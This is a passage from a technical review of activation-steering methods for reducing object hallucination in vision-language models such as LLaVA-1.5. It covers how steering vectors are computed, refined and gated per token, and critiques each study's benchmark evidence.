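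Words for real things fell in the ranking as the description went on, while words for invented things rose. Li and colleagues conclude that visual information gradually fades as the answer gets longer. But part of the pattern could come from how they chose the words. Once a caption has mentioned a dog, the model is less likely to mention it again, so the rank of "dog" should fall even if visual information doesn't fade. Words for invented things are on the list because the model wrote them, so if it tends to invent things late in an answer, the rank of those words has to rise late.

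Neither problem affects the words for real things that the description leaves out. These words stayed at an average rank of around 5,000, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the model perceives more than it mentions. That rank is well above the middle of the vocabulary, but the average covers all steps, including those where grammar rules out a noun, so it is hard to tell from it how close the model came to writing the missing words.

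They also found that meaningful words ranked highest in the second-to-last layer, while the last layer favoured function words such as "this" and "a".

To counter the fading, VISTA uses the image/no-image difference at the last prompt token as its visual steering vector. A program adds each layer's vector at every decoding step, then rescales the result to its original length:

h′ₜ = (hₜ + λv) · |hₜ| / |hₜ + λv|

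After rescaling, steering changes only the hidden state's direction, not its length. The size of the turn depends on the token, even though v and λ are fixed. With λ = 0.17, the setting for LLaVA-1.5, a v that is perpendicular to the hidden state and equally long turns it by about 10 degrees. If the hidden state is twice as long, the same v turns it by about 5 degrees.

VISTA also averages the predictions of the five layers before the last one and mixes that average into the final prediction with a weight of 30%. This step changes the output scores rather than the hidden states, so VISTA's results don't come from steering alone. With both steering and averaging, CHAIRs for LLaVA-1.5 fell from 46.4% to 20.4%.

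If visual information does fade during an answer, VISTA's correction is only a loose match, because it computes the steering vector before the first word and keeps λ constant throughout. Li and colleagues do account for fading between tasks by lowering λ to 0.01 on POPE, where the answers are too short for fading. RUDDER has an adaptive gate, but it also computes one vector per input.

### Retrieving a vector by meaning

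Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, prepare several directions in advance and pick one for each question. They group questions from AMBER and SEED, another image benchmark, into four clusters by meaning. They run the model on each question twice, once with the right answer appended and once with a wrong one, and record the output of every attention head at the last token. The average difference between the two outputs within a cluster, cleaned up with principal component analysis, is that cluster's truthfulness vector.

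For each new question, a separate text model computes an embedding, a vector that represents the question's meaning. The method uses this embedding to find the cluster with the most similar questions and retrieves that cluster's truthfulness vector. It also uses a visual perception vector, computed by comparing clean images with noisy copies, which apparently stays the same for all questions. It adds each vector only to the K attention heads where that vector is largest. In LLaVA-1.5, the largest truthfulness differences were in layer 30 and the largest perception differences in layer 31, so the two vectors mostly act on different heads.

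Yin and colleagues justify the clusters with a plot in which the truthfulness differences of the four clusters fall into separate regions. The separation could partly reflect question format, since the right and wrong answers are "yes" and "no" for some questions and two multiple-choice options for others.

Their direct comparison is more convincing. On MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions, they tested retrieval against a single vector that merged all four clusters. Retrieval did better for both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL on questions about existence, count, position and colour. On position questions, Qwen-VL did worse with the merged vector than with no steering. One weakness is that they also compared different numbers of clusters on MME, where four did best.

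On captions, the method lowered CHAIRs from 51.0% to 30.8%, or to 34.2% with the truthfulness vector alone. But retrieval depends only on the question's text, and researchers normally use the same CHAIR prompt for every picture. Every picture would then get the same truthfulness vector, so the 34.2% would be a good result for a fixed direction.

### Predicting a vector from the question

In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) compute a steering vector for each POPE question. They run LLaVA-1.5 once with the correct answer appended and once with the wrong one, then take the difference between the layer-14 hidden states at the last token. Since the correct answer isn't known in advance in actual use, they train a small network, L2S, to predict this vector from the hidden state at the end of the question. Training takes about a minute. They then add the same predicted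 vector at every token of the answer.

The table gives accuracy on the three kinds of POPE question, in percent. The "average vector" is the mean over all training questions.

| Absent objects | No steering | Average vector | L2S | Vector from the known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.1 | 83.5 | 87.7 | 89.9 |
| Popular | 80.2 | 78.4 | 83.8 | 88.3 |
| Adversarial | 77.0 | 76.2 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

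The average vector did worse than no steering. Parekh and colleagues suggest that the questions involve too many different objects for one vector to suit them all. A simpler explanation is that the differences between right and wrong answers largely cancel out when averaged. The correct answer is "yes" for half of POPE's questions and "no" for the rest, so the difference is "yes minus no" for one half and "no minus yes" for the other.

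If so, L2S mostly has to predict whether the answer is yes or no. A network trained on 70% of POPE might well do this better than LLaVA, just as the probes in inference-time intervention beat the model's own answers. The gain would then come from POPE's labels, and would be weak evidence that different images need different directions.

L2S had a much smaller effect on captions, which have no yes/no answer to predict. CHAIRs fell from 52.8% to 51.8% and CHAIRi from 17.3% to 16.1%, assuming the paper's two column labels are swapped, as the values suggest. Coverage rose from 71.2% to 73.5% with almost no change in length, so the captions improved slightly.

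### A new direction at every step

Recomputing the direction at every step is unusual. Jo, Bae and Kim (2026) write in *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* that hidden-state steering typically adds a vector computed beforehand. Two exceptions are SteerVLM and DARES, which builds its directions from the image features that the model is attending to.

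*SteerVLM* (Sivakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a module that computes a new shift for every token at every layer. A user writes one prompt for the wanted behaviour, such as "describes only visible elements", and one for its opposite, such as "describes elements not present". At each layer, the module receives the current hidden state, the hidden state the model would have had without steering, and one hidden state for each prompt. A small attention network combines these into a shift, and a gate multiplies each dimension of the shift by a number between 0 and 1. Both the direction and the strength can therefore change from token to token.

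The training data consisted of image descriptions and stories slanted towards an opinion, such as "Volunteering feels fulfilling", and contained no examples about hallucination. Even so, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE rose from 84.5% to 86.4%. Contrasting two prompts at each layer, without the module, gave 84.9%. Because a POPE answer usually depends on one word, the module's extra 1.5 points can't show that changing the direction within an answer helps.

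Jo, Bae and Kim's method, attention-space contrastive guidance (ACG), works inside the attention heads. A head's output is a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. At each decoding step, ACG computes this output twice for the newest token, once normally (O) and once with the image tokens masked out (T). The difference between O and T is the raw correction.

Some algebra shows what this does. Let a be the share of the head's attention that goes to image tokens, and I the average of the information it takes from them. Masking the image leaves only the text average T, so

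O = aI + (1 − a)T

O − T = a(I − T)

Adding γ times this difference raises the image's share of attention from a to (1 + γ)a. In LLaVA-1.5, the image receives about 9.8% of attention on average, so γ = 2.4, Jo and colleagues' main setting for this model, would raise that to about 33%. Without further changes, ACG is therefore equivalent to giving the image more weight in each head.

ACG then removes the part of the correction that is parallel to T. Doing this separately for each head leaves the text's contribution unchanged and increases only the part of I that is perpendicular to T. The removal reduced hallucination, lowering CHAIRi from 8.8% to 4.8% at about the same F1 score, which combines accuracy and coverage of objects.

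The algebra also shows that the correction is proportional to a, so it has little effect at steps where the model barely attends to the image. This is sensible for a word like "of", which depends little on the image. But if the model invents a fork because it is attending too little to the image, the correction will be weak when it is most needed.

#### How good is the approximation?

Masking doesn't fully reproduce a run without the image. Earlier layers have already mixed information from the image into the text tokens, and masking also shifts attention from the image to the text. Jo and colleagues compared the two on 500 POPE samples. The output scores from the masked run had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with those from the image-free run, and the ten most probable tokens overlapped by about 70%.

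The correction itself is less accurate, because subtracting two similar vectors magnifies their errors. ACG's shift in output scores had a similarity of only 0.59 to the real difference between scores with and without the image, or 0.47 without the removal step.

#### Results on captions

When Jo and colleagues limited captions to 128 tokens, ACG lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRi from 18.3% to 4.8% and raised F1 from 70.6 to 74.4. However, their experiment with noisy images starts from an unsteered LLaVA with a CHAIRi of 12.1% and an F1 of 77.6. Against that baseline, ACG still reduces hallucination a lot, but it lowers F1. They also chose γ using CHAIR itself. As they increased γ from 1.0 to 2.4, the average caption length fell from 91.6 to 72.4, and at 3.0 it was only 25.8.

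The effect depends strongly on the layer. Correcting only the first eight layers with γ = 2.5 gave a CHAIRi of 7.1%. Correcting layers 9 to 16 required γ = 8 to get below 7.1%, and at that setting the captions were half their original length.

### Can one vector work for every image?

Shi, Yang and Liu (2026) provide the best evidence against updating the direction frequently. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, they optimise a vector on a single image and use it for all others.

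They have the model write several captions for each candidate image and choose the image whose captions vary most in the amount of hallucination. This gives them a good and a bad caption of the same image. They then adjust the vector step by step so that adding it makes the good caption more likely and the bad one less likely. An extra term keeps the vector close to a reference, a weighted difference between the features of the real image and those of an image a text-to-image model generated from the caption.

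Their results for LLaVA-1.5 on 500 images, in percent, are as follows.

| Vector | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 14.0 | 81.0 |
| A separate vector for each image | 47.8 | 12.7 | 80.1 |
| The vector from one random image | 51.4 ± 3.1 | 13.5 ± 1.9 | 80.1 |
| Optimised on one selected image | 28.8 | 7.7 | 77.3 |

Using a separate vector for each image reduced CHAIRs by 5.2 points, while using a vector from a random image reduced it by 1.6 points. The 1.6-point reduction is smaller than the reported spread of 3.1, so vectors transferred poorly between images without selection and full optimisation. The optimised vector reduced CHAIRs far more than either, although it stays fixed.

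The comparison between fixed and renewed vectors is unfair because the separate vectors weren't optimised. Their scores are identical to those of an earlier method that uses the reference difference directly. The random-image vector can't have been fully optimised either, because Shi and colleagues optimised vectors on random images in another experiment and got an average CHAIRs of 24.6%. Those vectors lowered coverage to 67.4%, compared with 77.6% for the selected image in the same experiment. Optimising the vector therefore mattered much more than renewing it, but we can't tell from these results whether optimised vectors for each image would do better still.

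Unlike the others in this comparison, the vector is also added to the image tokens at one layer rather than to the answer tokens, so it changes what every later step reads from the image. A fixed change to the image tokens can still affect each word differently, because each word attends to them differently. Shi and colleagues report limited gains on yes/no questions, where optimisation can lead the model to give the same answer every time.

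In their safety experiments, Parekh and colleagues computed a separate vector for each potentially harmful or sensitive request. The average vector had a mean cosine similarity of 0.73 with the individual ones, so most of the direction was common to all the requests. This helps explain why a single vector can work well across many requests. Hallucination may be different, but the same measurement would be easy to make for captions.

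Researchers could also use ACG to isolate the effect of changing the direction during an answer. They could record its corrections for a set of captions, average them for each attention head, and apply the averages at every step with the same overall strength. If the resulting captions were just as accurate, the direction would not need to change. Jo and colleagues instead compare ACG with VISTA, which differs from ACG in where it steers, how strongly it steers, and how it changes the output scores.

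### What renewal costs

More frequent renewal doesn't necessarily cost more. The main question is whether a method needs another forward pass, meaning another run of the model.

| Method | New direction | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' optimised vector | Never | None beyond adding the vector |
| Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering | Per question | One run of a small text model |
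| L2S | Per input | One run of a two-layer network |
| VISTA | Per image | One pass over the prompt without the image, plus extra predictions from five layers |
| SteerVLM | Per step | A second, unsteered run alongside the first |
| ACG | Per step | A second attention average in each steered layer |

SteerVLM needs the hidden states that the model would have had without steering, so it requires a second pass through the model. In Sivakumar and colleagues' measurements, SteerVLM nearly doubled the number of arithmetic operations, from 1.06 × 10¹³ to 2.04 × 10¹³, and raised GPU time from 137 to 372 milliseconds. They suggest running the two passes in parallel, which would save time but not reduce the number of operations.

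ACG also updates its direction at every step, but it reuses almost everything the model has already computed. It took 1.19 times as long per image as unsteered LLaVA, or 1.05 times when applied only to the first eight layers.

Estimates of how much VISTA slows generation differ. Li and colleagues measured 27.5 tokens per second, compared with 35.0 without steering, so each token took about 1.27 times as long. Jo and colleagues measured 1.98 times the latency per image and count VISTA as needing three passes. Computing the vector requires extra passes only over the prompt, and Li and colleagues note that an efficient implementation can avoid running three separate passes.

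Most of these methods need little extra memory. One vector for each of LLaVA's 32 layers comes to about 131,000 numbers in total, or roughly a quarter of a megabyte at 16-bit precision, while the model's weights take up about 14 gigabytes. SteerVLM's module increases the number of parameters by 0.14%. Its unsteered run needs more memory than the module, because an efficient implementation would store that run's attention data for every token. For a prompt with LLaVA's 576 image tokens and a caption of ordinary length, that data would take up nearly 0.4 gigabytes.

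## How is a direction refined?

A difference of averages reflects every way the two groups differ, including unintended ones. Suppose 90% of the hallucinated captions in a dataset describe kitchens, but only 20% of the accurate ones do. The steering direction then includes 0.7 times whatever distinguishes kitchens from other scenes, so steering away from hallucination also steers the model away from kitchens.

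Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, created this problem deliberately in a text model. They steered towards ten concepts, using either examples with a natural mix of topics or a skewed set with about 90% from one topic. With the skewed set, the steering direction had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. They could subtract the topic direction only because they had introduced the skew themselves. Doing so raised the score to 0.583, so the topic direction explains the whole drop.

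A raw direction can also be incomplete. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) therefore adds related features that the examples didn't cover, and it also subtracts features that look irrelevant.

In vision-language models, a steering direction can capture unintended content, such as caption length. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) reports that VTI affects when a caption ends. In TLVS, the unintended content probably includes the difference between nouns and function words.

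### Training on corrected answers

TLVS has an optional second stage that trains its directions on the RLHF-V dataset, in which people corrected the hallucinated parts of a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues change only the directions and keep the model's weights fixed. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the directions are 30 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 123,000 numbers in total, compared with the model's seven billion weights.

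For each corrected answer, they run the model twice with teacher forcing, once with steering at a constant strength and once without. Both runs include the image. They then adjust the vectors to reduce this loss:

L = L_answer + 0.05 · L_drift + 0.10 · L_anchor

- L_answer is the average negative log-probability that the steered model gives to the tokens of the corrected answer. If steering raises the probability of a token from 0.2 to 0.4, that token's contribution falls from 1.61 to 0.92.
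- L_drift is the KL divergence of the steered model's predictions from the unsteered model's, averaged over the answer. It is largest when steering makes a token likely that was very unlikely before.
- L_anchor is the squared distance between each vector and its starting value, averaged over the layers.

Training takes 1,500 small steps. The program adds up the gradients from eight steps before each update, so the vectors change about 188 times.

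The loss gives every token of the corrected answer the same weight, whether or not the annotators changed it, and doesn't use the original hallucinated words as negative examples. Tokens that the model already predicts well have little influence on the training, so most of the training signal comes from tokens to which the model gave low probability. These include the corrections, but also any phrasing that the model was unlikely to produce. The vectors may therefore encode some of the style of the corrected answers as well as their accuracy.

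### Refined direction or small fine-tune?

Zhang and colleagues say this stage is meant to denoise and stabilize the vectors. Their evidence is the classifier that separates image-sensitive from insensitive tokens, which doesn't involve the refined vectors. They don't report the distance or angle between the initial and refined vectors.

The training settings allow the direction to change a lot. The optimizer, AdamW, typically changes each entry of the vector by up to about the learning rate, 0.0005, at each update, so an entry could move by about 0.09 over 188 updates. A typical entry in a unit vector with 4,096 dimensions is only about 0.016 in magnitude.

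The anchor term is also fairly weak. Turning all 30 vectors by 90 degrees without changing their length would add 0.2 to the loss, and turning just one would add a thirtieth of that. Ignoring the drift term, turning all 30 would still lower the total loss if it raised the probability of the answer's tokens by more than about 22% on average.

Adding a trained vector at each layer is very similar to BitFit, a fine-tuning method that trains only a model's bias terms (constants added inside each layer), although the gradients differ (*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, 2025). In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer on school maths problems. This raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same as training all the weights. For three other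 models, the vectors fell 5 to 7 points short of full training.

Similar behaviour doesn't show that two vectors are similar, either. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) steered models to admit when a hint had influenced their answers. They built some vectors from averages and trained others by gradient descent. The two kinds were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of at most 0.04 in absolute value, but had similar effects. On the dataset with the clearest effect, all four ways of building a vector increased admissions by 24 to 28 percentage points in the largest model. The cosine similarities come from a different dataset, where steering had little effect, which makes this evidence a little weaker.

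The second stage of TLVS is therefore effectively a small fine-tune that starts from the extracted direction. The starting point may still matter, since the unrefined vectors reduced hallucination even before refinement reduced it further. Training from random unit vectors with the same loss would show how much it matters, but Zhang and colleagues' ablations don't include this test. If random vectors worked just as well, selecting image-sensitive tokens would add little to the refined version.

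### Subtracting the language prior

*REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) refines a direction with geometry instead of training. It starts with images that each have an accurate caption and a version that GPT-3.5 rewrote to include invented objects. The model processes both captions with and without the image, and also processes a refusal, such as "I don't see any image here," without the image. The method records the hidden state at the end-of-text token in all five conditions.

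Wu and colleagues tested whether these states separate by plotting them for 1,000 images with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions. The groups overlapped in early layers and separated in deep ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that factual and hallucinated states are linearly separable, but t-SNE can't establish this because it distorts distances. Some separation is also expected because a refusal is very different text from a caption.

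They then compute two vectors from 100 pairs of captions:

v_raw = mean(image, accurate caption) − mean(no image, accurate caption)

v_prior = mean(no image, hallucinated caption) − mean(no image, refusal)

The raw vector is an ordinary image/no-image difference. The prior vector is meant to represent guessing without evidence. The two had a high cosine similarity in deep layers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the raw vector mixes visual information with the language prior. To separate them, REVIS subtracts the part of the raw vector that is parallel to the prior vector:

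v_vis = v_raw − (v_raw · v_prior / |v_prior|²) v_prior

For example, if v_raw is (3, 4) and v_prior is (0, 2), their dot product is 8 and the squared length of v_prior is 4. REVIS subtracts 8/4 = 2 times v_prior, or (0, 4), from v_raw. This leaves (3, 0), which is perpendicular to v_prior.

It isn't clear that v_prior represents guessing. A hallucinated caption also differs from a refusal in describing a scene, and an accurate caption read without the image differs in the same way. Wu and colleagues already have the hidden states for these accurate captions, so they could use them in place of the hallucinated ones and recompute v_prior. If the new vector pointed in nearly the same direction, REVIS would be subtracting a general tendency to describe things.

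#### Does the subtraction make steering more stable?

The main evidence for the subtraction is that the refined vector worked at higher strengths than the raw one. With the raw vector, performance fell quickly above a strength of 0.5. At about 0.7, CHAIR fell to zero, but only because the model was repeating itself or writing nothing. REVIS uses the refined vector at a strength of 1.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

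However, subtraction also shortens the vector. In the example above, its length falls from 5 to 3. If the cosine similarity between the raw and prior vectors were 0.9, the refined vector would be 44% as long as the raw one. A strength of 1.6 would then move the hidden state about as far as the raw vector did at 0.7. Wu and colleagues don't mention rescaling the vector, so the greater stability could come partly or entirely from the refined vector's shorter length. Comparing vectors of equal length would show whether it does.

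Steering with a refined vector can still make a model's output unstable. REVIS uses a gate that steers only when the hidden state points too far away from v_vis. Without the gate, LLaVA-1.5 fell into endless repetition even with the refined vector.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) found a similar pattern in text models. A vector that made models write analogies overlapped with the direction for the word "Imagine", and strong steering made the models repeat that word endlessly. Removing the overlap stopped the repetition, but the original and cleaned vectors performed about equally well at ordinary strengths.

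Even a perfect subtraction only makes two vectors perpendicular at one layer. Later layers can still turn a change along one into the behaviour associated with the other. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) used the same formula to remove an unwanted behaviour's direction from a steering vector, but the vector could still produce that behaviour. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), steering vectors for different traits had overlapping effects although their cosine similarities were at most 0.086. Some features may also be inherently inseparable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* gives the example of toxicity and negative sentiment, since toxic text is usually negative.

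#### Layers and results

REVIS steers only one layer. To choose it, Wu and colleagues ask the model yes/no questions about 100 other images. They search backwards from the last layer and stop at the first one where the hidden states for right answers are, on average, more similar to v_vis than those for wrong answers. The algorithm in the appendix then replaces this layer with the one where the gap in similarity is largest, so the exact rule is unclear.

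The choice of layer matters a lot. For LLaVA-1.5, REVIS had a CHAIRs of 30% when steering the second-to-last layer, 41% when steering one layer earlier, and 51% one layer later. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, steering layer 27 gave 25%, while steering layer 26 gave 32%, slightly worse than no steering.

The table shows scores in percent without and with REVIS. MM-Vet is a general test of visual question answering.

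| Model | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | POPE accuracy | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.0 → 25.0 | 8.1 → 8.2 | 88.2 → 90.0 | 70.2 → 72.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.0 → 30.0 | 15.8 → 14.2 | 85.6 → 86.7 | 35.9 → 33.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30.0 → 26.0 | 7.5 → 6.3 | 88.5 → 89.1 | 47.0 → 47.5 |

VTI lowered Qwen's MM-Vet score to 56.4, so REVIS reduced general ability much less. REVIS's effect on Qwen's captions is less certain. The CHAIR test used 100 images, so the improvement is only six captions. At six strengths between 1.0 and 2.0, CHAIRs varied from 25% to 30% with no clear trend, and the reported 25% is the best of the six. CHAIRi didn't improve, which could mean that the captions mentioned fewer objects overall or that the invented objects were concentrated in fewer captions. The result for LLaVA-1.5 is too large to be noise. For InternVL3.5-8B, both measures fell clearly, CHAIRs from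 30% to 23% and CHAIRi from 9.1% to 5.7%.

These results don't isolate the effect of the subtraction. The main comparisons don't include the raw vector with the same layer and gate.

### Training against an adversary

In *Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) learn a direction from the model's right and wrong answers. They ask the model yes/no questions with known answers and record its hidden state z at the last token, usually at layer 24. They label each state by whether the answer was right, so a wrong "no" about an object that is present counts as a hallucination, even though the model has invented nothing.

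Their method, AOD, uses a unit vector v to split each hidden state into two parts:

z = (z · v)v + remainder

Two small neural networks then predict from these parts whether the answer was right. The classifier receives only the part along v, and the adversary receives only the remainder. Training makes each network as accurate as it can be for a given v, while adjusting v to make the classifier more accurate and the adversary less accurate. To adjust v against the adversary, training uses a gradient reversal layer, which passes the remainder to the adversary unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back to v. If training succeeds, the part along v contains all the information about whether the answer is right, and the remainder contains none.

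This addresses incompleteness more than contamination. The adversary penalizes v for leaving out information about right and wrong answers, but not for including anything else. It may even push v back towards the raw direction. Let d be the difference between the average hidden states for wrong and right answers. The same difference in the remainder is

d − (d · v)v

This is zero only if v is parallel to d. Otherwise, the averages of the remainders still differ, and the adversary can use that difference. The classifier can pull v away from d, so the trained v is probably a compromise. Cheng and colleagues don't report its similarity to d or how accurate the adversary was after training.

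#### Removing a component instead of adding a vector

To steer, AOD changes the hidden state as follows:

z′ = z − γ(z · v)v

The change is proportional to z · v, so its size depends on the current state and varies from token to token, even though v and γ are fixed and there is no gate. The table shows the component along v before and after each kind of edit.

| Component before | Subtracting v | Removal, γ = 1 | Removal, γ = 2 |
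|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

The result is the same if v points the opposite way, so AOD doesn't need to choose a sign, which is a problem for the principal component in TLVS. The drawback is that AOD treats positive and negative values alike. Cheng and colleagues recommend setting γ between 1 and 2, but if positive values went with wrong answers and negative values with right ones, γ = 1 would erase the difference and γ = 2 would swap the two. The edit makes more sense if all the values have the same sign and are larger for wrong answers, but Cheng and colleagues don't report where the values lie.

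The full method also uses contrastive decoding. It makes a second version of the hidden state with the component increased, computes output scores from both versions, and exaggerates the difference between them. This makes generation 2.2 to 2.3 times slower, compared with 1.1 times for removal alone. The table shows accuracy on POPE in percent. It includes Activation Steering Decoding, which uses a plain difference of averages.

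| Model | No steering | Activation Steering Decoding | AOD, removal only | Full AOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.5 | 88.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.0 | 91.5 | 92.5 | 94.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 84.1 | 85.4 | 88.6 | 91.4 |

Removal alone provides most of the gain, beating the plain difference by about one point for two models and by three points for InternVL3. The full method also lowers CHAIRs by 1.3 to 3.4 points.

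For each hallucination benchmark, Cheng and colleagues trained v on a random 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest, so these results do not measure performance on unfamiliar data. POPE has several questions about each image, so the same image can appear in both the training and test sets.

Their transfer tests also gave conflicting results. On AMBER, a direction learned from questions about objects had little effect on questions about attributes or relations, and vice versa. But the direction learned from POPE, which only asks about objects, raised LLaVA's score on a text-reading benchmark from 16.8 to 27.2 and Qwen's score on college-level questions from 51.9 to 57.6. Cheng and colleagues describe the direction as a universal bias, which fits the POPE result but not the AMBER result.

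### What each method can remove

| Method | Labels it needs | What it can remove | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLVS refinement | Answers corrected by people | Anything that makes the corrected answers less likely | The style of the corrected answers |
| REVIS | Pairs of accurate and hallucinated captions, plus yes/no questions to choose the layer | One direction specified in advance | Every other unwanted direction |
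| AOD | Yes/no questions with known answers | Information that doesn't help predict right and wrong answers, but only indirectly | Anything that goes along with wrong answers in the training questions |

The corrected answers are the labels that take the most work to produce, because people have to find and rewrite each error. They are also the only labels here that cover mistakes in a model's own long answers, since REVIS uses artificial errors and AOD uses short answers to yes/no questions.

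None of the three methods was designed to remove word class from its direction. REVIS is the least likely to pick it up, because it compares the same caption at the same token with and without the image. AOD always reads an answer token, so its direction is more likely to pick up the difference between "yes" and "no". In TLVS, refinement would reduce a general push towards nouns only if that push made the corrected answers less likely.

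Researchers could also control for word class in TLVS by using the REVIS formula to subtract a noun/function-word direction from each vector. They would then restore the vector's original length and check whether hallucination still falls by as much.

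## How is steering strength set at each token in vision-language models?

A well-chosen direction can still cause problems if a program adds it to every word. Zhang and colleagues tested this before designing the gate in TLVS. They took a description that a model had written without steering and used teacher forcing to see how steering changed the negative log-probability (NLL) of each token:

ΔNLLₜ = NLLₜ with steering − NLLₜ without steering

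A positive ΔNLL means steering made the token less likely. For example, if the probability of "fork" falls from 0.6 to 0.2, ΔNLL is about 1.1.

One study compared two steering schedules that used the same direction and layers. The first applied the same strength at every token. The second was an oracle that used AMBER's annotations to find the words for real and invented objects, then steered strongly at those words and weakly elsewhere. Because the oracle needs the right answers in advance, it is only useful for diagnosis.

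Constant steering changed the probabilities of many background words and some correct object words. Oracle steering mainly changed the probabilities of object words. This partly follows from the design, since weaker steering at a word should change its probability less. The more informative finding is that strong steering at object words had little effect on the words around them, even though later words attend to the steered hidden states.

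The experiment doesn't show how much harm constant steering does, because the evidence is a plot without averages over a dataset and the paper doesn't give the steering strengths. A change in probability also doesn't always change the text. If the probability of "of" falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the model will almost certainly still write "of".

### The TLVS gate

TLVS has no annotations for new images, so it estimates where the image matters. At each decoding step, the model predicts the next token with and without the image, given the same preceding text. The gate computes the KL divergence between the two predictions:

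VSₜ = sum over all tokens w of p(w | image) · log [p(w | image) / p(w | no image)]

This is the average Δₜ over all possible next tokens, weighted by each token's probability given the image. Unlike Δₜ, it doesn't depend on which token the program picks.

Three steps turn the divergence into a strength:

1. Standardise it, using the mean and standard deviation from calibration data: zₜ = (VSₜ − 0.0913) / 0.293.
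2. Subtract an offset of 2.25, divide by a slope setting of 1, and apply a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1: gₜ = 1 / (1 + e^−(zₜ − 2.25)).
3. Scale the result to the range from 0 to 1.5: λₜ = 1.5gₜ.

| Divergence | Standardised | Gate | Strength before the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.14 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 3.10 | 0.70 | 1.05 |

Suppose again that the image raises the probability of "broccoli" from 0.05 to 0.60, and that all other tokens become less likely in proportion. The divergence is about 1.15 and the strength is about 1.2.

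The strength never reaches zero, because it is 0.11 before the cap even when the two predictions are identical. In a 90-token caption with five object tokens at 1.05 and 85 background tokens at 0.13, the background tokens would receive about two-thirds of the total strength, although each would get only an eighth as much as an object token.

Finally, a cap limits the strength where the model is confident, but the paper describes this cap differently in two appendices. In one, the cap ranges from 0 to 1.5 and is based on entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. In the other, the default uses a "margin-based" measure with an upper bound of 2.0, but the formula isn't given. A bound of 2.0 would have no effect on its own, because the gate never exceeds 1.5.

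The cap protects words the model is sure about, including confident mistakes. It may also counteract the gate, since a large divergence often comes from the image making the model confident.

#### Can the gate find hallucinations?

The gate measures how much the image changes the model's prediction, not whether the predicted word is wrong. If the language prior causes a hallucination, the model may predict the hallucinated word with or without the image. Suppose "fork" has a probability of 0.5 with the image and 0.6 without it, and the other tokens change in proportion. The divergence is only 0.02 and the strength about 0.11, so "fork" is steered as weakly as a word like "of". Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report higher average strength at hallucinated object words than at correct ones.

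The timing is also unclear. The strength at each step depends on the model's predictions for that step, but the program has to steer before the model makes them. Measuring the divergence and then steering would take three runs per token, two to measure and one to steer, but the paper reports two. The strength may take effect one step late, in which case steering meant for "fork" would affect the word after it.

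In the ablations, the gate did better than constant strength with the same refined directions. For LLaVA-1.5, it lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER from 28.1% to 19.7% and raised coverage from 44.5% to 51.8%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the hallucination rate fell from 20.0% to 16.7% and coverage rose from 48.9% to 51.2%. But the gate probably steers less on average, and weaker constant steering might also have recovered some coverage. A comparison with constant steering at the gate's average strength would separate the effect of varying the strength by token from the effect of lowering it overall.

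### RUDDER

The TLVS gate needs a second run of the model at every step. RUDDER, from *Adaptive Residual-Update Steering for Low-Overhead Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision Language Models* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by taking both its direction and its gate from the run that generates the answer. It is based on the same premise as VISTA, that visual information fades during an answer, so it captures that information while the model processes the prompt.

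Before answering, the model processes the image and prompt together in one pass. During this pass, RUDDER records what the self-attention part of one layer adds to each token's hidden state. It averages these updates over all image and prompt tokens, optionally giving larger updates more weight, and scales the result to length 1. This vector, which Zou and colleagues call the CARD vector, is specific to each image and prompt but stays the same throughout the answer. They compute it from layer 30 for LLaVA-1.5, layer 28 for Idefics2 and layer 1 for InstructBLIP.

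CARD also contains information about the prompt, because it isn't the difference between activations with and without the image. When Zou and colleagues computed it without the image, the vector turned by about 40 degrees on average. They take this consistent rotation as evidence that CARD captures visual information. But the two vectors are still similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.76.

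#### The Beta Gate

At each step, the Beta Gate measures the cosine similarity sₜ between the current hidden state and CARD. It then computes

aₜ = softplus(k·sₜ + c)

bₜ = softplus(−k·sₜ + c)

gₜ = aₜ / (aₜ + bₜ)

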